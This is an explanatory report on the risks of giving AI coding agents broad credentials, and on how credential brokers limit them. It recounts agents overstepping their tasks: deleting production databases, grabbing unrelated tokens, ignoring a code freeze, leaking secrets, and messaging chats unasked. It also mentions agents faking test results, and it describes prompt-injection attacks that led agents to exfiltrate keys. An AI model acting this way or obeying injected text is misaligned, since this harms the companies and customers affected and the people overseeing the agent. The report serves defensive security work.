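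Employees are also better than agents at noticing when a job has turned into something else. OpenAI imagines an agent that processes invoices and finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. Renewing it would let the invoice processing continue, and the agent may have permission to pay that supplier. An employee would recognise the renewal as a new contract and ask someone, but the agent might just pay.

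Agents' speed makes such mistakes harder to catch. Clinton cites a 2026 report by the Ponemon Institute, which studies information security, in which organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident caused by an insider, but an agent can do a great deal of damage in about a minute. A company may also run hundreds of copies of one model, and a trick that works on one copy will probably work on many of the others, whereas employees tend to fall for different tricks.

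Agents also constantly read text written by strangers, and *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) lists source comments and tool output among the places where such text can act as an instruction. Engineers read comments and tool output too, but they don't generally follow instructions they find in a comment in somebody else's code.

Auth0 goes too far in claiming that an attack that works on an agent will work every time, as an attack on ordinary software does. Anthropic reports that on one prompt injection benchmark, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, rising to 5–6% when attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt as they went. The attacker's real advantage is that repeated attempts take little effort. A person who received a hundred versions of the same suspicious email would probably report it long before the last one.

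An employee who misuses access can lose a job or face prosecution, and most people care what their colleagues think of them. Parkinson and colleagues observe that an agent has "no fear of audit," so a system has to enforce its limits instead of relying on deterrence. The person or company that deployed the agent still answers for what it does. Clinton thinks this works well enough when an employee is at the keyboard directing the agent, or when the agent has its own account with a single narrow job. Responsibility becomes unclear when an agent uses a person's identity in systems that the person isn't watching, such as when a developer leaves an agent running overnight with all of the developer's logins.

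## What happens when an agent with broad access makes a mistake?

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. No attacker was involved. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it used a token that PocketOS had created for a different job. The fullest account comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the next day.

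### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Crane gives this sequence of events:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of a system that developers use for testing.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, which is a unit of disk storage that PocketOS rented from a cloud provider called Railway.
3. It needed a token to do this, so it searched for one and found it in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
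4. The agent sent Railway's API a single request to delete the volume. The volume held the production database.
5. Railway's API accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume's backups went too, because Railway kept them in the same place.

The deletion took nine seconds. Crane restored the newest backup he could still find, which was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some of PocketOS's newest customers no longer had accounts in the restored database, but the payment system was still billing them.

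Crane had alerted Railway within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway restored the data on the Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacting Crane, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, ABC News, 2026). *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full."

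Railway gave its own account a few days later in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which explains that the agent had used an old route into Railway's systems. When a person deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard, the company waited 48 hours before erasing it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. The API deletion also made the backups look unavailable, though Railway keeps additional disaster backups at another site. Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy the company used for the recovery.

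Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API and to the backups. It has also promised to review how customers create tokens. Its account differs most from Crane's on this subject. Crane wrote that nobody could limit a Railway token and that every one was "effectively root," meaning it had unlimited power. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered narrower tokens, including some limited to one project or one environment, such as staging. The PocketOS token was the broadest type and covered everything in the account.

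Abdelwahab and Crane both seem to be partly right. A token confined to staging couldn't have deleted the production volume. But the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes limit where a token works, and Crane also complained about what a token can do there. If PocketOS needed the token to manage its live service's domains, the token had to work in production, so even a project token might have allowed the deletion. Railway does offer finer permissions in a separate login system, which it built for outside apps.

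### The agent's explanation

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume or read Railway's documentation, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane treats this reply as a confession, and most of the press coverage quotes it.

The evidence for the main events doesn't depend on the agent's confession. Railway confirms that it received an authenticated request to delete the volume, and that the token had access to the whole account. Crane knew what task he had set and what he had made the token for. But the confession is the only evidence that the agent believed the volume belonged to staging alone, and the main evidence for why it thought a deletion would help.

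The model's explanation is weak evidence of what caused the mistake. The model wrote it afterwards from the text in its prompt, which by then included the command, the damage and a question from an upset user. The explanation may be accurate, but the model could have written an equally fluent one if something else had caused the mistake.

The agent also somewhat overstated its fault. The rule it quoted prohibits destructive Git commands unless the user explicitly asks for them. Deleting a cloud volume isn't a Git command, so the agent broke the spirit of the rule but not its wording. Anyone who writes safety rules for an agent faces this problem, because a list of forbidden commands will leave out some dangerous ones.

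### The dispute over blame

Crane mainly blames Cursor and Railway. He points out that he was using a top-of-the-range model with explicit safety rules, so a vendor can't reasonably tell him he should have bought a better one. He accuses Cursor of advertising guardrails against destructive actions while relying on written instructions that the model could ignore. He also cites an earlier case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the order, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a critical bug in a mode meant to restrict what the agent does.

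In a statement to ABC, Cooper put more of the responsibility on the customer's side, describing a "rogue customer AI" that held a token with full permissions and happened to call an old part of the API. Abdelwahab was more self-critical in a post, conceding that Railway's process for creating tokens made it easy to end up with a broad one by accident.

PocketOS also made mistakes. Somebody left a powerful token in a file that the agent could read, and the company had no recent backup outside Railway. Railway had warned in its documentation that wiping a volume also deletes the volume's backups. Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. He doesn't say in his post whether anyone approved the agent's command, or whether PocketOS had set Cursor to run commands without asking.

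Security companies tended to see the incident as a failure of access control. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* quotes Darren Guccione, the head of Keeper Security, calling it "an access control failure enabled by unconstrained autonomy." Aaron Rose of Check Point argues that an agent in production needs its own account, with only the permissions it needs to do its job. Both companies sell security products, but the facts support them here. The model made a bad decision that a better model might have avoided, but it could carry out that decision only because a token for managing domains could also delete databases. Even Railway agrees that the token was too powerful for its job.

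Each step in the chain had a fairly simple fix. Some of the fixes below come from Crane, and others from Aembit, a company that sells access management for software.

| What happened | What would have stopped it | Who could have done it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chose to delete a volume | A rule, enforced by software, that a person must approve deletions | Cursor or PocketOS |
| It found a token in an unrelated file | Keeping long-lived tokens out of files the agent can read | PocketOS |
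| It contacted Railway's API | A network block on that address | Cursor or PocketOS |
| A task in staging reached production | Credentials that work in only one environment | PocketOS, by choosing a narrower token |
| A token for domains could delete data | A token limited to managing domains | Railway |
| The deletion took effect immediately | A 48-hour delay, or a confirmation that the agent can't give itself | Railway |
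| The backups disappeared with the database | Recent backups somewhere the token can't reach | Railway or PocketOS |

Any one of these safeguards would probably have spared PocketOS's customers the disruption that Saturday. Most of them work whatever the model decides, unlike a written instruction to be careful. Only the delay and the separate backups let someone undo the mistake after it happens.

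Crane told ABC that he still uses AI every day and that it would be "stupid not to," but that he had thought his company was protected.

### Other kinds of mistake

The agent at PocketOS searched for a credential, but agents in other incidents already had the access they misused and made a different kind of mistake.

In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, a company that lets people build software in a browser, deleted a live database. This happened during a public test by Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, according to *Don't Let Your Corporate Agentic Brain Be The Next Honey Pot* (serendb, 2026). The project was under a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. The agent evidently still had access to the database, so the freeze worked only as long as the agent complied. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* reports that the security organisation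 OWASP now lists the case among the risks of AI agents, as an example of damage without an adversary.

The Kiro incident of December 2025 took place at AWS, a company with far more expertise. An engineer there was using Kiro, AWS's own coding agent, to fix a problem in the service that shows customers what they are spending. The agent decided to delete and recreate part of the production environment, which took the service down for about 13 hours. *AI Agents Gone Rogue*, a list of incidents kept by the authorization software vendor Oso, says that Kiro acted without a colleague's approval and had broader permissions than expected.

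Amazon replied that the cause was misconfigured access controls. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* disputes how much this explains, arguing that a senior engineer with the same permissions would have asked a colleague before tearing down a production system over a small bug. Docker has an interest in the answer because it sells software for isolating programs. The two explanations are compatible. If Amazon is right, narrower access would have prevented the outage even though the agent's judgement was poor.

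Sometimes an agent deletes data by accident while running a command meant for something else. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I'm to blame"; Antipov, 2026) retells a Reddit post by a developer who, in July 2026, connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the production database of a personal website and let it run commands and fix problems by itself. The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure, to compare two versions of that structure. For this comparison, Prisma needs a "shadow database," a scratch copy that it wipes at the start of every run. The agent gave Prisma the address of the production database instead, so Prisma wiped it.

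Prisma emptied the database and started rebuilding it from an out-of-date set of instructions. All 22 tables lost their contents, including users and reviews, and two of the tables disappeared because the old instructions didn't include them. The agent noticed within minutes, stopped, and told the developer what it had done. Much of the data could be recovered from backups and other sources. This account relies on one person's post, though Prisma has described the same incident and confirms that its tool behaves this way.

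Watching for dangerous commands might not have prevented this wipe, because the name of the command, `prisma migrate diff`, sounds as though it only reads data. A person asked to approve it could easily have said yes, and an agent told never to delete data might have run it anyway. The wipe would have failed if the agent's login had only allowed it to read the production database.

Writing for Prisma, Madden (2026) argues instead in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that these are failures of tools more than of agents. Database tools have long been designed for users who know what they are doing, and agents make the same mistakes with them as people do, only faster. When a tool blocks a destructive command, its error message often names the option that overrides the block, and an agent trying to finish its task may use it. Madden says this is how an agent that was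 asked to change a database field dropped 87 tables. A settings file pointed at the production database, and the tool didn't check for that.

The newest version of Prisma has no shadow database and no command for wiping everything. These changes would have prevented the July accident, and they protect people as well as agents. But Madden, who is promoting the new version, admits that no tool can stop a program with the production password from connecting directly to the database. Madden also says that many developers hand over that password because it's convenient, especially on small projects.

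An agent can do harm without changing any data. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, reports on a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the computer's environment variables instead and leaked live passwords. Over ten sessions, the assistant repeatedly read whole configuration files, and the secrets it exposed included tokens for a human resources system. It presumably needed only one or two settings, but nothing limited it to those. The article relies partly on the assistant's own admission, so the caution about PocketOS's confession applies here too.

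A user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, reported a similar incident on a Google forum in *Antigravity agent exposed local secrets and performed unrequested external API calls*. The agent opened the project's `.env` file, printed the secret tokens for several Telegram bots, and used them to try to message a number of chats. The user hadn't asked for any of this. The owner of a leaked password has to replace it even if nobody saw it, but a message to a stranger is harder to take back.

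Agents can also make things up. Oso describes one that invented an ID number for a public code repository. The number happened to belong to a real repository, and the agent deployed that repository's code to a company's project on Vercel, a web-hosting service. The code was harmless only by luck, because the agent had permission to deploy code from anywhere without a check on the source.

### How often does this happen?

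Nobody has published reliable figures on such mistakes. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) comes closest to a systematic survey of the cases. Halamish and Tokarev, who work for the data-security company Cyera, gathered 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, using incident databases, the security press and online forums. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the data, identify cases of damage by agents and group them, then reviewed the results by hand. That left 344 verified cases that mattered to businesses. In 188 of them, an autonomous system caused harm with no outside attacker.

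The collection shows what kinds of damage occur. The largest group is deletion and destruction of code, with 65 incidents, most of them involving coding agents. Another 30 incidents disrupted a service or something physical, and in 23 the damage was hard to see, for example because an agent had invented records or faked a test result. Nineteen caused financial harm, and in three of those, an agent stuck in a loop ran up a bill of $47,000. A spending limit would have helped with the bills, but narrower permissions might not have, since each request could have been legitimate by itself.

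The numbers need some care. Halamish and Tokarev give a total of 188 incidents, but their three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137, which makes 218. They don't explain the difference, though some incidents may belong to more than one category. The collection also includes robotaxis and customer-service chatbots, which have little to do with coding. Its entry on PocketOS says the company permanently lost some recent data, a month after Crane and Railway had both announced that the data had been recovered. If the entry on the best-known case contains such an error, the entries on obscure cases could well contain more.

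Cyera also sells a product for controlling agents, so it benefits if companies worry about them. But even an accurate list from a neutral source wouldn't give a failure rate. A researcher would also need the total number of tasks that agents carried out, which nobody outside the vendors knows. 188 failures would be one in a thousand if agents performed 188,000 comparable tasks in that period, but one in a million if they performed 188 million.

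The number of failures is uncertain too. Halamish and Tokarev think they have found only a fraction of the real total, because companies have little reason to publicise a leaked key they replaced in time, and may not notice some leaks at all. Stories of dramatic deletions spread easily on social media, so the collection probably overrepresents them.

For the same reasons, the collection can't show whether agents are getting more dangerous. It contains only 27 cases from January to November 2025, but the number rises sharply from December. Halamish and Tokarev link the rise to companies adopting coding agents. Wider use or greater press interest could produce that pattern even if each agent was becoming more reliable.

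Surveys of companies have a similar limitation. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a survey by the research firm EMA. The 65% includes companies whose agents overstepped only once in a year as well as those whose agents did so every day, and acting out of scope could mean anything from editing an extra file to deleting a database.

A list of failures leaves out the agents that had broad access and did nothing wrong with it, so it can't show how much more often things go wrong with broad credentials than with narrow ones. The case for narrower access therefore has to rest on how much damage each mistake can do, and individual incidents are much better evidence of that. Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions counts what agents did but doesn't record which actions were mistakes. Vendors are in the best position to combine incident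 and usage data, because they can also count the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

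## What happens when someone else steers the agent or steals its keys?

Nobody attacked PocketOS, but an attacker can misuse an agent's credentials by writing instructions that the agent will follow or by taking the keys from the computer it runs on. Keys also leak without an attack when the agent's software saves them in a file that a developer later publishes.

### Instructions that reach the agent

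In February 2026 Anthropic ran an internal exercise in which a researcher, playing an attacker, emailed an employee to ask for help and included a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The email looked like ordinary collaboration and the prompt looked like a list of setup steps, but one step was to read the file where AWS's tools store their keys and send its contents to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. In 25 runs of the same prompt, Claude sent out the credentials 24 times.

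Many defences against prompt injection compare what an agent is doing with what its user asked for. If a user asks for a summary of a web page and the agent starts opening key files, a filter can detect the mismatch. Here there was no mismatch, because the request to send the file came from the user. A filter can't detect that the employee didn't know what the prompt would do.

Anthropic concludes that the only defence that works in this situation is to restrict the agent's environment, either by blocking the outgoing request or by keeping the key file out of reach. Claude Code on a laptop does neither by default, though its optional sandbox restricts the network. Claude Code might still prompt the user to approve the upload, but an employee who trusted the email would probably approve it.

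After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's own agents read Slack. The team added distinctive text to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

An attacker can steer an agent without an employee's help if the agent reads the malicious text on its own. *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Copilot's command-line agent that the security company Adversa AI published in October 2026. Copilot was in autopilot mode, which lets it work without stopping to ask, and the user told it to read a single web page. The page contained hidden instructions in a form that safety filters couldn't read. Within 28 seconds, Copilot had sent the contents of the project's production password file to Adversa's server, and nothing on the screen showed the transfer.

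One model carried out the attack in half of the attempts, and two others refused. Copilot's Auto setting picks the model, and according to Adversa the user doesn't see which one it picked. The same request could therefore be safe in one session and leak passwords in the next.

GitHub declined to treat the finding as a vulnerability, saying the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content. That definition is defensible, since the agent only used access it already had, but it isn't much help as a guide to safe use. Developers routinely look up unfamiliar web pages, and they can't check each one for hidden text before asking an agent to read it. If GitHub is right that the risk belongs to the user, the user has more reason to care what the agent can reach while it reads. Even Copilot's sandbox might not have prevented the leak, because by default it leaves the project folder readable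 and allows internet access.

Public bug trackers expose agents to more strangers, since anyone can post to them and some companies have agents read every post. The newsletter tl;dr sec summarises a flaw that the researcher Adnan Khan found in Cline, a coding agent whose releases reach millions of developers. Cline used Claude to sort incoming issues. Any GitHub user could have written a malicious issue title that set off a chain of events and gave them control of Cline's official releases. Cline dealt with the problem only after Khan made it public, and has since removed the sorting workflow.

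In July 2026, Noma Security disclosed that a stranger could extract private code from one of GitHub's Agentic Workflows by posting an issue in a public repository. Cross (2026) explains in *Prompt Injection Flaw Leaked Private Code via GitHub* that the workflow had standing read access to every repository in the organisation, public and private. GitHub designed these workflows so that the agent never sees the token, but an agent that can read private code can still repeat it in public. If the workflow had been able to read only the public repository, it would have had no private code to leak.

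After seeing injection attempts in public repositories, Microsoft (2026) studied Claude Code Action, which runs Claude Code inside GitHub's automation service. The software removed keys from the environment of shell commands, but the agent's file-reading tool could still find an API key until Anthropic fixed the problem. Microsoft advises companies to treat a workflow as high-risk if it handles untrusted text and also has secrets, file-reading tools or a way to send messages out.

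On 5 December 2026 Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, reported that 531 web domains were serving the same file, disguised as a backup tool. Abbi Labs' *Breakdown* explains that the file tells coding agents to copy a project's entire history to an unfamiliar server, and includes safety caveats that make it look responsible. Nearly all the sites with a known address use the same hosting provider, which suggests a single operator. Unit 42 doesn't know whether any agent has followed the instructions.

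### Why a low success rate still matters

The best models resist most prompt injections. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that injections against Claude Opus 4.7 had a success rate of 0.1% for one attempt and 5–6% for 100 attempts on a benchmark by Gray Swan, an AI security company.

Repetition alone could account for that increase. If each attempt independently had a 0.1% chance of success, at least one in 100 would succeed about 9.5% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). The measured figure is somewhat lower, so adapting the attack doesn't seem to have helped much, though the 0.1% is rounded and the comparison is rough.

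An attacker can also try many agents at once by putting instructions on a public page. If 1,000 agents read the page and each has an independent 0.1% chance of obeying, the chance that at least one obeys is about 63%.

A benchmark also measures only particular attacks on a particular model. Adversa's page worked half the time against one of Copilot's models, and the prompt in Anthropic's exercise worked 96% of the time. Adversa was demonstrating a working attack, and Anthropic was repeating one that had already succeeded. These aren't typical attempts, but a real attacker would also reuse whatever worked.

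The breadth of an agent's credential determines how much a successful attack exposes. Suppose a company has 200 repositories of roughly equal value, and an injection succeeds in one agent run in 1,000. A token that covers all the repositories exposes 200 times as much in each successful attack as a token that covers one. With the broad token, the model would have to be 200 times more resistant to keep the expected loss the same, so that an injection succeeds in only one run in 200,000.

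Networks can widen an agent's reach in the same way. Companies can connect Codex's cloud agent to their internal systems through Tailscale, which links a company's machines into a private network called a tailnet. Heaton quotes Tailscale: "By default, Codex could reach nearly everything in your tailnet." Tailscale recommends giving the agent its own identity on the network so it doesn't inherit the access of whoever set it up.

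Anthropic warns that a single injection can also affect later sessions, because it can end up in the notes an agent saves and reloads every time it starts.

### Keys taken from where the agent runs

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, lost a key in March 2026 because of a faulty login check. One of its researchers was running agents on a computer rented personally from Amazon and controlling them through a web dashboard the researcher had written with AI. The dashboard was supposed to admit only people who signed in through Google, but a bug silently disabled that check and left the dashboard open to the whole internet for several days (METR, 2026).

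METR suspects the attacker was looking through newly registered websites for ones that seemed to involve AI agents. The attacker asked one of the researcher's agents for its API key, got it, and added an SSH key to the computer as a way back in. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used the API key to run publicly available AI models, using up about $600,000 in credits. METR didn't lose that money, because the models' developer had given it the credits for free.

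The dashboard broke Saltzer and Schroeder's rule about fail-safe defaults. Its login check failed by letting everyone in, so the dashboard kept working normally for its owner.

The stolen key was narrow in one sense, because it only gave access to models that anyone can pay to use. But METR says it had no way at the time to cap spending on keys of this kind, and since it wasn't paying for the credits, no budget ran out. Heavy use didn't look suspicious, because METR's evaluations routinely involve huge numbers of requests and produce many spurious errors. Its internal usage dashboard also didn't show everyone the requests that the developer was rejecting for exceeding rate limits.

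The theft could have been much worse if the researcher had held more powerful credentials. METR sorts its data and keys into four categories:

1. Material that it has published.
2. Unpublished results from public models, and keys to those models.
3. Results from private models, and keys to private models or to models without their usual safeguards.
4. Highly sensitive information, such as details of a model's architecture or its release date.

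Researchers can work fairly freely with the first two categories, while METR keeps the other two behind barriers. The researcher whose computer was exposed had no access to what was behind them, so neither did the agents or the thief. METR's investigation, which its security consultant Calif checked, found that the attacker had taken only the one key.

Such a separation works only if people put things in the right category. In May, METR found that it had accidentally loaded some private-model data into a database meant for less sensitive results, and that a bug in a public website made the database's unpublished contents accessible. An outside researcher found and reported the bug. A group of attackers probing METR's systems that month had tried the same part of the website, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug.

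METR has since tightened its rules about putting its keys on personal machines, and it now reviews the security of any app a researcher wants to put online. It has also shortened the lifetimes of credentials, narrowed some permissions, started monitoring for unusual use of keys and added spending alerts where it can. A spending alert would probably have exposed the theft well before three weeks had passed, though somebody would still have had to see it and cancel the key.

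METR's attacker had to find an exposed website, but in a software supply-chain attack, developers install the thief's program themselves as part of other software. One such attack, Shai-Hulud 2.0, began in November 2025. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* analyses what the attack collected from 6,943 machines, which included 33,185 different secrets, or almost five per machine. The secrets appeared 294,842 times, so each was stored in about nine places on average. Most of the machines (59%) were servers that build and test code automatically rather than developers' own computers.

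Malware can steal the keys on a developer's machine whether or not an agent is present. But a local agent inherits those keys, so a developer who stores more of them there for the agent to use also exposes more of them to theft.

Attackers have also started using the agents' own settings. Heaton describes another of Unit 42's findings, a program that had spread through more than 400 packages on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. It steals cloud keys and deployment secrets, then plants hooks that run it again whenever the developer starts an AI coding session. Claude Code's sandbox wouldn't confine such a hook.

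Claude Code used to have a related weakness. It normally asks users whether they trust a folder before running anything from it, but between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the user answered. In one case, a developer who downloaded someone else's project to review it could have triggered a hook hidden in the project's settings. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the answer before reading those settings.

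### Keys the agent's tools leave behind

When Claude Code asks permission to run a command, the user can choose "Yes, and don't ask again." Claude Code can then save the approved command word for word, including any password in it, in a settings file in the project folder. In November 2026 the security company Apiiro reported how often these files end up on public GitHub pages.

Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of the file, according to Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). Of these, 1,122 (about 1.1%) held at least one secret, for a total of 1,379 different secrets. More than a third of the secrets gave direct access to a database. They also included 43 SSH logins for public servers and 23 AWS keys. The most serious included the owner's password for a database of medical records and an administrator's cloud key belonging to a company that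 sells databases.

Press reports give different totals, partly because Apiiro also searched more widely. It found another 1,160 secrets in old versions of the file, in settings files that teams share on purpose, and in saved conversations with agents, bringing the total to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) mistakenly gives 1,122, the number of current files, as the number of secrets in them.

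*The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)*, from bdtechtalks, reports that the security company Lakera had earlier found the same problem on npm. Lakera scanned about 46,500 packages and found the settings file in 428 of them. Thirty-three of those files, or about one in 13, contained working credentials. That is a much higher rate than Apiiro found on GitHub, though from a far smaller sample.

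When Claude Code creates the file, it tries to keep it private by adding it to a list of files that Git should ignore on that computer. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* ("Claude Code stores passwords in approvals"), lists three situations in which this fails: the folder becomes a Git repository only later, someone works on the project from another computer, or someone has already committed the file. In the last case, Git keeps tracking the file, and each new approval goes into it without a warning. Claude Code doesn't add the file to the project's own ignore list, which would be copied to other computers along with the project.

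Boris Cherny, Anthropic's head of Claude Code, replied that the file is meant to stay on the user's computer and that people must have created and committed these copies by hand. But in 539 of the 1,105 repositories Apiiro traced, a commit that lists Claude as a co-author had changed the file, which Apiiro takes as a sign that Claude often commits the file itself. Cornelißen notes that Claude Code's instructions for committing code warn about other files that tend to contain secrets, but not about this one.

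Cherny also recommended auto mode, in which software handles most approvals and the user has no list of rules to maintain. When a reader pointed out that the same leak can happen if auto mode asks about a sensitive command, Cherny answered "good catch." Anthropic plans to try a basic scan for secrets. A user had reported the problem in August 2025, but a bot closed the report in January after 60 days without activity.

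Existing scanners, which Cherny also recommended, would have caught many of these secrets but not all. Apiiro ran two common ones, and 215 of the 1,122 files got past both. Cornelißen explains that scanners mostly look for the distinctive formats of API keys, whereas a database password typed into a command can look like an ordinary word.

Deleting the file from a project doesn't solve the problem, because Git keeps the old versions and other people may have copied them. Apiiro found 734 secrets that survived only in a project's history. The fake backup file on those 531 domains contains instructions for agents to upload this same history. Apiiro therefore advises developers to replace every password and key the file has ever held before cleaning up.

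Narrower credentials would have made these leaks less serious. A leaked password that can only be used to read test data does far less harm than a leaked owner's password for a medical database. A credential's lifetime matters at least as much as its scope. In half of the repositories, the leak had been public for at least 217 days. Temporary keys from an AWS role would have expired long before Apiiro found them. Apiiro didn't test whether the secrets it found still worked, but one company it contacted confirmed that its key did.

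## Can an agent use a credential without holding it?

An agent can use a credential without holding it if a credential broker outside the agent's environment attaches the credential to approved requests. The agent gets the result but never sees the credential, so nobody can trick the agent into revealing the credential, and its tools can't save it in a settings file.

Most agents hold the credentials they use. In *SUDP*, Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026) call this arrangement "authorization by exposure", because letting an agent do one thing means giving it a secret that it could use again for something else. They cite an audit in which 520 of 17,022 add-on "skills" for agents leaked credentials.

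### One request, step by step

Claude Code's optional sandbox includes a broker, through a feature called masking. The user lists a credential in the settings and names the hosts that may receive it. In one of Anthropic's examples, the user masks GH_TOKEN, an environment variable that holds a GitHub token, and names `api.github.com` as the only host for it. If the agent then runs a command to list a repository's open issues, this happens:

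1. Claude Code starts the command with a placeholder in GH_TOKEN. The placeholder is a string created for that session, and GitHub wouldn't accept it.
2. The command puts the placeholder in its request, just as it would with a real token.
3. The request leaves through a proxy, a program that passes on network traffic. The proxy runs on the user's machine but outside the sandbox, and the command has no other route to the internet.
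4. The proxy checks that the user allows connections to `api.github.com`.
5. It decrypts the request, finds the placeholder, checks that this host may receive this token, and swaps in the real one.
6. It encrypts the request again and forwards it to GitHub, which sees an ordinary request with a valid token.
7. GitHub's answer comes back through the proxy, and the agent reads the list of issues.

If the command prints its environment variables or writes them to a log, only the placeholder appears.

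The proxy has to decrypt the request because programs normally encrypt web traffic all the way to its destination. An ordinary proxy can see which host a program is connecting to and can block the connection, but it can't change a string inside the encrypted request. The command's encrypted connection therefore ends at Claude Code's proxy, which opens a second one to GitHub. This works only if the command trusts the proxy's certificate, the file that proves a server's identity, in place of GitHub's.

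Decryption is a separate setting, which Anthropic still labels experimental. If the user masks a token but forgets to turn on decryption, the placeholder reaches GitHub unchanged and the login fails. This mistake doesn't expose the token, which fits Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

Each secret needs its own list of hosts because the proxy would otherwise put the real token into any request that contained the placeholder. An attacker could tell the agent to send the placeholder to another site on the user's list of allowed domains, and the proxy would replace it with the working token. This can still happen if the user names no hosts, because Claude Code then substitutes the token in requests to every allowed domain. Claude Code also ignores masking rules in a repository's own settings files, because a malicious project could otherwise list its author's server as a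 permitted host.

For requests to AWS, the proxy has to sign the request again with the real key. A GitHub token travels inside the request, where the proxy can replace it, but an AWS secret key stays in the program, which uses it to calculate a signature from the contents of the request. AWS checks that signature. A command that has only a placeholder key calculates the wrong signature, and the proxy can't correct it by swapping strings.

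The proxy recognises these requests by the access key ID, the part of an AWS credential that is sent with the request, so the user has to mask both the ID and the secret. If only the secret is masked, the proxy doesn't recognise the request and AWS rejects it. The proxy also can't re-sign some requests, including streaming uploads and presigned URLs (links with a built-in signature), so it blocks them.

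Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a slightly different method for Docker's agent sandboxes. The proxy looks up the credential on the user's machine, usually in the operating system's keychain, and writes it into the part of the request that carries the login, replacing anything the agent put there.

### Checking the action as well as the address

Masking restricts a credential to a host, but one host can offer hundreds of operations. For example, the same GitHub address accepts requests to list issues and to delete repositories. A proxy that can interpret requests can allow some operations and block others.

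Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy of this kind, which Claude Code on the web uses for Git. The Git program in the agent's virtual machine logs in to the proxy with a limited credential made for the purpose. The proxy verifies that credential and checks the Git operation, for example by confirming that a push goes to the permitted branch. It attaches the real token and sends the request to GitHub only after these checks pass. The real token stays encrypted on Anthropic's servers.

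Anthropic seems to have relaxed the branch check since then. An earlier version of *Configure cloud environments* also said that pushes worked only on the session's current branch, but by November 2026 the proxy no longer restricted which branches the agent could update. A vendor can change what its broker permits without anyone changing the token.

The same service handles requests to GitHub's API. If the user hasn't supplied a token, the agent's commands receive the text `proxy-injected` in place of the token, and the proxy substitutes the real credential. GitHub's command-line tool still works normally.

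Another way to check the action is to look at the request's method, which roughly indicates what the request does. GET usually means reading, while PUT, POST and DELETE usually mean changing something. NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* shows a proxy that lets an agent read from GitHub's API but not write to it. When the agent tries to add a file, the proxy blocks the PUT request and logs the reason. This rule works less well for services that use POST for everything, including reads, because the proxy then has to examine the request's body.

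*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a prototype that does examine the request body. The agent first asks for permission to make one kind of request, such as a POST to a particular path on a particular host. Before adding the key to a request, the broker checks the method, host, path and size, and whether the body fits an agreed template. For SSH, the broker runs the remote command itself, after checking that the command matches an approved pattern and that the remote computer is the expected one.

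Jin and colleagues used scripted prompts to try to get API keys out of three systems. The two that gave the key directly to the agent leaked it every time, and CapSeal never did. In a second test, they tried to make each system use a credential on the wrong host or for the wrong command. None of the three did, even the two without CapSeal's checks, so this test doesn't show whether those checks help. They also found that the broker added only about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request and 0.2 to an SSH command, so speed is a weak argument against brokers.

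### Another container, or a vault

A broker doesn't need placeholders if the agent's software sends its requests straight to the broker. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes agents used in healthcare, each with a proxy in a separate container alongside its own. The agent sends requests without a credential to a local address, and the proxy adds the key and forwards them, so the agent's container holds no credentials. An earlier audit had found the organisation's credentials scattered across shell settings, `.env` files and configuration files that any user of the machine could read.

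Benkovich and Valkov (2026), in *Agyn*, describe a platform with finer separation, in which each MCP server runs in its own container with its own files. A secret goes only into the container that needs it, never into the agent's. The platform also gives each agent a certificate that identifies it when it starts, so services inside the platform can tell which agent is calling, and administrators can list the services each agent may reach. Agyn deletes this identity when the agent stops, which by default happens after five idle minutes.

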